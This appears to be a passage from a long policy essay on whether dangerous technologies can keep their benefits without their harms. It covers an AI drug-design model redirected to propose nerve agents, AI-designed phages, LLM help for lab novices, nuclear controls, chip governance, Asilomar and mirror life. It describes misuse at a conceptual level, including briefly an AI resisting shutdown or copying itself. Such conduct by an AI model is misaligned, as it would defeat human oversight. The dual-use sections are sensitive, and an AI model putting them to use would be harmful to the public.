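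The company's model proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule scores higher if the model predicts that it will act on the disease, and lower if it is predicted to be toxic. Ekins and Urbina made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the model ran on an ordinary Mac and produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included VX (one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made), several other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than VX.

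Such a small change was enough because designing drugs requires identifying poisonous molecules in order to reject them, and the same information can be used to find poisons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, calls these methods "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". The model's information about toxicity is the source of both the benefit and the danger, so if the company deleted it, the model would propose dangerous medicines. The overlap also goes beyond side effects, since VX acts on the same protein as some drugs for Alzheimer's disease.

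The company never made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the model predicted. The list included known nerve agents that the model had not seen in training, which is some evidence that its predictions were sensible. But those agents give an attacker nothing new, and a new weapon would still require people who could make it, handle it safely and deliver it. Margaret Kosal, who studies weapons of mass destruction, says in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that these steps are difficult for known chemicals and harder for ones nobody has studied. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes often failed at things that seemed possible in theory.

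A chemical also does not spread from person to person the way a virus can, so even a successful new nerve agent would probably not kill on the scale of a pandemic. The demonstration matters more as proof that people can easily redirect a medical model than as evidence of catastrophic risk from chemicals.

Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published the results in 2022. In his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that they left out sensitive details and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Ekins and his colleagues recommended a form of tiered access, in which developers keep such models on their own computers and offer them through an online service, where they can check who is asking and limit what each user gets. One company can't achieve much this way, because similar software is freely available.

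### Viruses designed to kill bacteria

Evo 1 and Evo 2 are genome language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as ChatGPT learned patterns in text. Researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute used them to design bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered the first version of the work in September 2025, before peer review.

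King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) published the reviewed version as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. They started from ΦX174, a well-studied phage with only 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The models generated thousands of new genomes based on it, and the researchers picked nearly 300 to make and test. They assembled 285, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Of these, 16 produced working viruses, or about one in 18.

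The medical purpose is to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* cites official estimates of more than 2.8 million resistant infections and more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States. Phages can kill such bacteria. Bacteria can become resistant to phages too, but a mixture of different phages is harder to resist. A mixture of the AI-designed phages soon overcame the resistance of two *E. coli* strains to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

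No patient has received the designed phages. Before one could, researchers would have to test them on bacteria from real infections, check their genomes for harmful genes, learn how the immune system responds and find a reliable way to manufacture them, according to *Combating antimicrobial resistance through multimodal data via artificial intelligence*. Like the antibiotic synthecin, the phages are promising, but most of the slow work is still to come.

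eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a blogger with some academic background in phages, thinks people have exaggerated both the novelty and the medical promise. The researchers gave the models extra training on ΦX174 and its relatives. The blogger compares this to training a language model on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, asking it for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, and then announcing that it can write poetry.

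The comparison seems partly fair. The models started from an existing virus, ΦX174, which is about as simple as viruses get. A coronavirus genome is more than five times as long. But some designs differed from the template in ways that mattered. One used a protein from a distantly related phage to pack its DNA, and the mixture succeeded where natural phages failed. If the blogger is right, the models are less useful and less dangerous than the headlines suggest, because usefulness and danger both depend on how far the models can depart from known viruses.

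Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that Evo 2 then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Kovac, think further training could partly undo this exclusion, though nobody yet knows how easily or how completely.

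Excluding human viruses from the training data separated the dangerous capability from the useful one, which was not possible with the toxicity model. The phage researchers lost little, because they could still train on more than two million phage genomes and didn't need human viruses. A vaccine researcher would lose much more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how scientists used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how well the virus would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. A model trained without data on human viruses can't help with that. So developers can remove dangerous capabilities from some medical tools with little loss, but in others they would have to give up the medical benefit too.

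### More attackers or worse attacks

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models might enable more people to do harm, because they explain existing knowledge to non-experts and help them troubleshoot. Design tools, which learn from biological data and propose new proteins or organisms, might increase the maximum harm a skilled group could do, and might eventually help such a group create a pathogen worse than any in nature.

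History offers some support for the first concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons, although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant that explained things and helped solve problems might have got him past some of his mistakes, but acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons. On the second concern, governments have often found biological weapons too unpredictable to use. The United States developed some in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. Better design tools could make such weapons more attractive to states.

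The two effects multiply, because expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does. If language models doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, and design tools doubled the damage, expected harm would be eight times greater.

Building only narrow AI would address just one of the two dangers Sandbrink distinguishes. A society that did so would give up the general language models that might help beginners, but it would keep the narrow design tools that might make the worst attack worse. It would still gain some protection, since only people with considerable skill could use those tools or turn their designs into something real.

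### What happened when beginners used language models

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of Sandbrink's argument in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

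Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, which involved a virus not known to cause disease. The main test was whether they could complete a core sequence of three tasks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with parts of the work, such as learning to keep human cells alive, which 69 percent of the people with models managed, compared with 55 percent of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success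 less likely, to 2.62 times.

The small effect is surprising because these language models had outscored experts on written biology tests. One reason may be that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, above any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells in a dish look like. The models also gave many wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and beginners have trouble recognising wrong answers.

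So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling in the odds of finishing due to language models. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the language-model group to finish.

The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, sometimes in simplified form. It was harder in that they worked for only four hours a day for eight weeks, while a determined group could spend years and might include trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from language models than novices do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise mistakes. That would be the reverse of customer support, where the least experienced workers gained most.

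The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about trained people or newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Narrow systems outside biology

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first large-scale harms from AI may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Biology and computer security are two such areas. A program that only found and exploited software flaws could help someone shut down hospitals or a power grid.

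Autonomous weapons can be just as narrow. A drone that finds and attacks people needs to recognise targets and navigate, but not to write an essay or run a business. If such drones were cheap, a small group might be able to kill on a scale that used to require an army.

The most dangerous narrow system might be one that only gives advice. Suppose a government uses AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way. If the system checks its sensors once a minute and mistakes something harmless for an attack in one check in a million, it would raise a false alarm about every two years. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false, yet a leader might have only minutes to decide whether to believe one.

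In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a mistake. An officer who had seen an AI system get thousands of things right might be less willing to overrule it. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who faced much lower stakes than a nuclear war.

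AI could also make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone advice. Nuclear-armed countries deter attacks partly because some of their weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike. If a narrow system became very good at finding submarines, a country that feared losing its weapons might be tempted to use them early in a crisis.

| Narrow system | Benefit | Main danger | What else someone needs to do harm |
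|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design model | New medicines | Misuse | A laboratory, chemicals and skilled chemists |
| Genome model | Treatments for resistant infections | Misuse | A laboratory, DNA and skilled biologists |
| Program that finds software flaws | Safer software | Misuse | A computer |
| Autonomous weapon | Fewer soldiers at risk | Misuse, accidents and concentrated power | The weapons |
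| Nuclear warning aid | Faster warning of an attack | Accidents | Nothing, because the missiles are already in place |

### Which dangers depend on a system with its own aims

AI can be misused without having any aims of its own, because the attacker supplies them. It can also cause accidents without having aims. For example, a warning system that mistakenly reports an attack can start a war.

Narrow AI could also concentrate power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse to carry out orders. Surveillance systems could replace many informers, and autonomous weapons could replace many soldiers. The more of this work machines do, the fewer people a ruler has to keep loyal, and the harder it becomes to remove him. Keeping AI under human control does not help, because the danger comes from the people who control it.

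Specialised AI mostly avoids the danger of a system that pursues its own aims and resists being shut down. To resist, a system would have to notice that people intended to shut it down, understand how they might do it, and make plans involving computers, money and other people. A genome model only outputs DNA sequences, so it has no way to form such a plan, and its operators can switch it off whenever they like.

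Transformer goes further and says that loss of control requires artificial general intelligence. This may be slightly too strong where computers are concerned. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It was very simple, but it spread through much of the early internet and did far more damage than he had intended. People got rid of it within days. A narrow agent that was excellent at hacking and could copy itself might be much harder to remove, even if it could do nothing else.

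Building only narrow AI would therefore remove most of the danger of losing control of AI, but leave much of the other dangers, including that of a person using a design tool and a laboratory to cause a catastrophe. The more likely that route is compared with loss of control, the less this restriction would help.

### Whether control of laboratories and DNA would be enough

Supporters of narrow AI can reply that its dangers are easier to contain. A design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and defenders need to block only one of the physical steps in making it. The novice trial supports this reply, since most participants failed even though they had a laboratory.

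The best-developed safeguard is screening DNA orders. Most researchers order long stretches of DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with a database of known threats and check suspicious orders before filling them. Sandbrink considers screening one of the most effective measures available, because any biological design, whether from a person or a machine, must be made into physical DNA before it can do anything.

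Screening also does little to hinder medical research. A scientist who wants to test a new phage or vaccine can still order the DNA, perhaps with a short delay. The AI model keeps all of its abilities, and screening separates harmful uses from beneficial ones later, when someone orders DNA to make what the model designed. This is especially valuable when developers can't remove a dangerous capability without losing its benefits.

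One of screening's two main weaknesses is that much of it has been voluntary. If nine companies in ten screen their orders, a dangerous order can still go through the tenth. Xinhua reports that Inglesby and Hanke called in August 2026 for the law to require screening.

The other weakness is that screening against a database of known threats may miss a new one. *From prompts to genomes* points out that the less a designed sequence resembles natural ones, the less a comparison with them reveals about its safety. Sandbrink suggests that screening software should also predict the shape of the protein that a DNA sequence produces and compare it with the shapes of known harmful proteins. This defence would use the kind of AI that helps drug designers. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* notes that the phage study does not show that existing screening would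 miss a dangerous sequence. The study does give screeners a reason to test their systems before design tools improve much further.

Safeguards on chemicals are weaker. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that, according to the researchers behind the toxin demonstration, companies that make chemicals to order face few checks. A government that wants a biological weapon can also avoid safeguards by building its own laboratories and exempting them from its rules.

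Controlling the design tools themselves would be difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Many are free to download. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable general models, so a government would have far fewer developers to supervise. In that respect narrow AI is harder to govern than general AI, so the physical steps matter more.

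Containment is therefore a fairly strong answer to biological risks, at least while laboratory work remains difficult and if governments make screening universal. It is of little use against computer attacks, which need no materials, and it would not prevent a war that began with a false alarm. Protection against such a war has to come from giving leaders more time to check a warning before they act on it.

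## Nuclear energy: an attempt to keep the power and prevent the bomb

Since 1946, governments have tried to control the physical steps that lead to a nuclear bomb, much as DNA screening controls a step towards biological weapons. They wanted reactors for electricity, research and medicine without letting more countries build bombs, but reactors and bombs need the same materials.

### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

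Reactors and bombs both rely on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. Materials that can sustain such a reaction are called fissile, and the two that matter most are uranium-235 and plutonium.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and to about 90 percent for a typical bomb. Making reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to make weapons material. From 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 of them uranium-235, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms to make 4 percent fuel, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. By engineers' more exact measure of effort, which allows for the uranium-235 lost in the waste, enriching to 4 percent takes about three quarters of the work of enriching to 90 percent.

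Plutonium forms inside any reactor that contains ordinary uranium. A large power reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms a year, and inspectors treat 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. But the plutonium is in intensely radioactive spent fuel, and extracting it takes a special chemical plant. A country with reactors but no way to enrich uranium or extract plutonium can't turn its fuel into a bomb.

### A plan to own the dangerous steps

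In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a member. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In it, they unanimously concluded that an agreement not to build bombs, checked by inspectors, would fail.

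Peaceful and military nuclear programmes follow nearly the same steps for most of their development, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. The consultants doubted that talented people would want such a job, or that inspectors who did no research would recognise a new method. Countries that suspected their rivals of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

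The consultants' alternative relied on the need for uranium to make any bomb. An international authority would own the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that can be turned into bomb material with uranium's help). It alone would mine them, enrich uranium, produce plutonium and study explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under licence. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light" whatever the owner planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find the mine.

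Barnard and colleagues classified small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine as safe. They also included power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which contains material that makes it useless for a bomb until somebody removes it. A country that seized the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. But the safe reactors could not be fully separated from dangerous ones, which were needed to make their fuel. About half of all atomic power would therefore have remained an international monopoly.

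The line between safe and dangerous moved, as the consultants had warned it would. They had expected denaturing to work for both uranium and plutonium, but in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with what it later called reactor-grade plutonium.

### From the Baruch Plan to a treaty

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) recalls that Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto to protect them.

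The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before controls began, and the Americans wanted the controls first. The Soviet worry was reasonable, since even the letter accompanying the original report noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and another also blames secrecy, domestic politics and the early Cold War. The gentler version might have failed too, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

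In December 1953 President Eisenhower reversed the order with Atoms for Peace, a programme that spread the benefits first. The United States trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors in return for promises of peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promoted nuclear energy and checked for misuse but had no monopoly on mines or enrichment plants.

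The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty formalised the exchange of inspection for access to nuclear technology. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article III, all other members accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them help in developing it.

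The treaty lets members enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes under safeguards. Barnard and colleagues had thought inspection could not make this safe. A member can also leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. That is much less warning than the two or three years Barnard's group had hoped for. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

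In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, but any device that could do this could also be used as a bomb. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore had the nuclear-weapon states provide the explosions for other countries, though little came of the idea. A company with tiered access might similarly run a powerful AI model for customers without giving them a copy.

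### India's test

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not violated it, but the test showed how little a supplier could do once a country had a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium.

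The main exporters began meeting the following year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell listed equipment only under safeguards and to show restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium-extraction plants. This revived part of the 1946 idea, since the suppliers paid special attention to the few steps that lead to a bomb.

### How well the separation worked

The approximate figures today are:

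| | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries that have generated nuclear electricity | 35 |
| Countries that still do | 30 |
| Countries that have built nuclear weapons | 10 |
| Countries that explored or began a weapons programme and stopped before building one | 20 |
| Nuclear share of the world's electricity | 9% |

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory. Eight of the ten countries that built bombs have also generated nuclear electricity, and more than 25 other countries have generated it without ever building a bomb.

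One reading of this record is that the separation largely worked because the dangerous steps were few, costly and visible. Most countries with reactors buy their fuel, so they don't need an enrichment plant. Israel and North Korea built weapons without commercial nuclear power stations, so banning nuclear electricity would not have stopped them. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the controls some credit for the slow spread of weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism.

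It is hard to say how much safeguards did to keep countries from building the bomb. Germany and Japan had American protection and less need for a bomb of their own. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programmes under American pressure. Safeguards may have reassured these four countries that their neighbours were not cheating, but probably did not change their minds on their own.

The other reading is that the separation partly failed. Pakistan's programme drew on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a European company that enriched uranium for power stations. By 2025 Iran, a member of the treaty, had enriched uranium to 60 percent, which takes about 98 percent of the work needed to make weapons-grade material. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants that June, so controls alone had not kept the peaceful and military uses apart. The treaty has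 limited how many governments could start a nuclear war, but the nine nuclear-armed countries still have about 12,000 warheads, and the danger of a war remains.

The benefits were also smaller than people had hoped. In the early 1970s the IAEA expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s.

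Most of that shortfall arose because reactors cost more than their builders expected and accidents turned many people against them, not because of controls meant to prevent bombs. The controls did hold nuclear energy back somewhat. In the 1970s, the United States abandoned plans to recycle plutonium from spent fuel, partly to discourage other countries from doing it. But countries that already had the bomb, which had much less to fear from these controls, also built far fewer reactors than planned.

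A scientific panel that Barnard and colleagues quoted in 1946 expected atomic power mainly to supplement coal and oil, and thought that research and medicine might benefit more than electricity generation. Doctors now use radioactive materials in tens of millions of procedures a year. These materials were among the safest items on the 1946 list, so their medical benefit was one of the easiest to separate from the danger.

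### Treating chips like uranium

The nuclear approach could work for AI only if developers depended on a scarce input that inspectors could find, and if there were a clear line between safe and dangerous grades of AI.

Many writers propose specialised computer chips as the scarce input. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Training and enrichment are both slow, expensive and hard to do without specialised equipment.

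Chips may even be easier to control at the source. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use good the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while only one company can do some steps in making advanced chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), gives the example of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus next to a nuclear power station, and points out that outsiders can detect both.

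Chips are harder to track than uranium once they leave the factory, because they are not radioactive and detectors at a port won't find them. Inspectors who find a data centre must still work out what its chips are doing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that preparation could make these problems about as manageable as those of nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and at least a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly.

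*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes controls that resemble the 1946 plan. Governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training above a set amount of computing. An unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Some proposals for tool AI also rely on limits on computing.

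A limit of this kind would need constant revision. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one would take 100 chips a little over six years from now at the slower rate, and less than two years from now at the faster one. Inspectors might well miss a cluster of 100 chips, even if they could find one of 100,000.

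Uranium enrichment became easier too. Barnard and colleagues noted that the huge size of the wartime plants was "not a law of nature", and centrifuges later cut the electricity needed by more than 90 percent, which made plants much easier to hide. But however efficient centrifuges become, a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material. AI may have no similar minimum. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how advanced abilities are spreading to models small enough to run on consumer devices. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials focus on computing partly because it suits the export controls they already know how to enforce, though data and algorithms also determine what a model can do.

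### No reactor grade, and no limit on copies

Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is as confidently as a laboratory can measure how enriched uranium is. Barnett warns that test scores are hard to translate into a level of risk.

An agreement could still set rules for what goes into a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research. This would be a form of denaturing, like leaving human viruses out of Evo's training data. The difficulty is that a model trained on little code would probably be a poor programmer, whereas denatured uranium runs a power station about as well as the original.

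The ease of copying software is a more serious problem for the comparison. Nuclear secrets have leaked many times, but Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. Someone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, already has the finished product. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Accounting for uranium at enrichment plants would offer little protection if thieves could copy what they stole, as they can with weights.

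Governments would also find it hard to reverse a mistake. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records, but a country that deletes a model can't prove that no copy survives.

Chip controls might still limit the damage after a model leaks, because running a million copies takes a great many chips. Controls could therefore hinder threats that depend on huge numbers of AI agents, including some forms of loss of control. They would do little against a person who wants one copy to help design a virus, since a few chips are enough to run it.

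Writers who accept these differences still find parts of nuclear history useful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the analogy "functional and institutional, not literal". It describes chips that run only if several parties approve, a design modelled on the locks that stop one person from arming a nuclear weapon. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) tentatively suggests that partial controls may be more feasible than a single world monopoly.

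The main difference is that governments have less time to act on AI. The treaty came 23 years after the first bomb and could still help, because every additional bomb required more uranium or plutonium. Controls on AI chips would have to come before a dangerous model's weights spread, because after that anyone could copy the weights. Yet Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), expects that building comparable institutions for AI could take "years or decades".

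## Genetic engineering and ozone-destroying chemicals: two separations that went further

Two other attempts to keep a technology's benefits without its dangers went further than nuclear controls did, and both began in the summer of 1974. In June, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Companies eventually replaced the gases with others that did the same job. In July, eleven biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments in genetic engineering. The biologists then contained the danger while they learned how large it was.

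### A pause in genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, made some of the first by attaching genes from the bacterium *E. coli* to the DNA of a monkey virus that can cause tumours. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Laboratory bacteria that picked up the virus's genes might carry them into the staff. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he stopped the work. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance, and the bacteria copied and used it.

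*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by the biologists Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One type gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them seem to have complied.

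The pause created a problem because nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the later discussions, asking how anyone could learn the reality "without taking a minimum of risk". The biologists chose to do the experiments behind barriers.

### Matching the precautions to the danger

In February 1975, 155 people, 21 of them journalists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They voted by a show of hands on each part of a draft statement. The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, let most research resume if the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk:

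| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | DNA from most cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth; access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; weakened bacteria |
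| High | Work that could produce a severely dangerous organism | Airlocks and showers; treated air and waste; weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |
| Too high for now | DNA from the most dangerous germs; genes for toxins | Wait |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that participants held unscheduled workshops in their free time to design them. A bacterium that needs laboratory food will die outside the laboratory, so this safeguard works even if somebody drops a flask and the bacteria escape.

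In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so about ten would still survive a spill of that size, and about 100,000 would survive a spill of ten litres. The Asilomar statement had asked scientists to put off growing batches larger than ten litres if the bacteria made something harmful.

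No law enforced the guidelines, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Private companies complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

### What the caution cost

The moratorium lasted seven months, and American scientists waited another year and a half for the official guidelines. In 1978, researchers at the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre produced human insulin in bacteria. US regulators approved it in 1982, and a hepatitis B vaccine made in yeast followed in 1986. People with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so even a two-year delay would probably have caused few deaths.

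The guidelines did hinder some scientists. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene, because cloning human genes required the strictest kind of laboratory and the team had no access to one at home. Genentech's group avoided this requirement by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, agrees that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, but he attributes the delay to the difficulty of manipulating genes.

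### Whether the biologists were lucky

Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments, and Berg knows of no documented harm to public health. He concludes that the people who saw no risk in 1975 were right. Imperiale and Casadevall also call the original fears "greatly overstated".

If the organisms were never dangerous, their safety record doesn't show that the barriers would have contained dangerous ones. Containment failed elsewhere in 1978, when smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above. Asilomar's good outcome was therefore probably due more to the harmlessness of the bacteria than to the rules.

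The rules were still a sensible choice for people who did not know this. They imposed little burden, and that burden shrank each year as evidence of safety accumulated and the NIH relaxed them.

The conference also left out deliberate misuse. Berg explained that biological warfare with these methods seemed far off, and that the organisers had three days to deal with accidents. Using weakened bacteria makes accidents less dangerous, but it doesn't stop somebody from choosing a strong strain. Governments dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar. It now has 188 members but no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly tried to genetically engineer deadlier weapons after joining. The same freedom to recombine DNA led indirectly to the phages that AI models recently designed.

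### Mirror life: where containment would not be enough

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Nobody can make one yet, but scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

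Individual mirror molecules could make good drugs. The body's enzymes fit normal molecules and have trouble breaking down reversed ones, so a mirror drug might last much longer. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists warned that the same property could protect a mirror bacterium. Immune systems might barely respond to it, and natural phages could not infect it. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people and in a large share of animal and plant species. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had previously worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

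Adamala and colleagues considered the Asilomar solution, a mirror bacterium that depends on nutrients not found in nature. They rejected it because the bacterium might evolve to survive without them, and because anyone who obtained it could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Researchers could not rely on learning by experience either. A strategy report from the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that containment may become impossible with the first successful experiment.

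The scientists therefore recommended that nobody build a mirror organism or fund attempts to do so. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror proteins for research or drugs, and they wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. Both the benefit and the danger come from the reversed molecules, but the danger also requires an organism that reproduces. A drug does not need to reproduce, and chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

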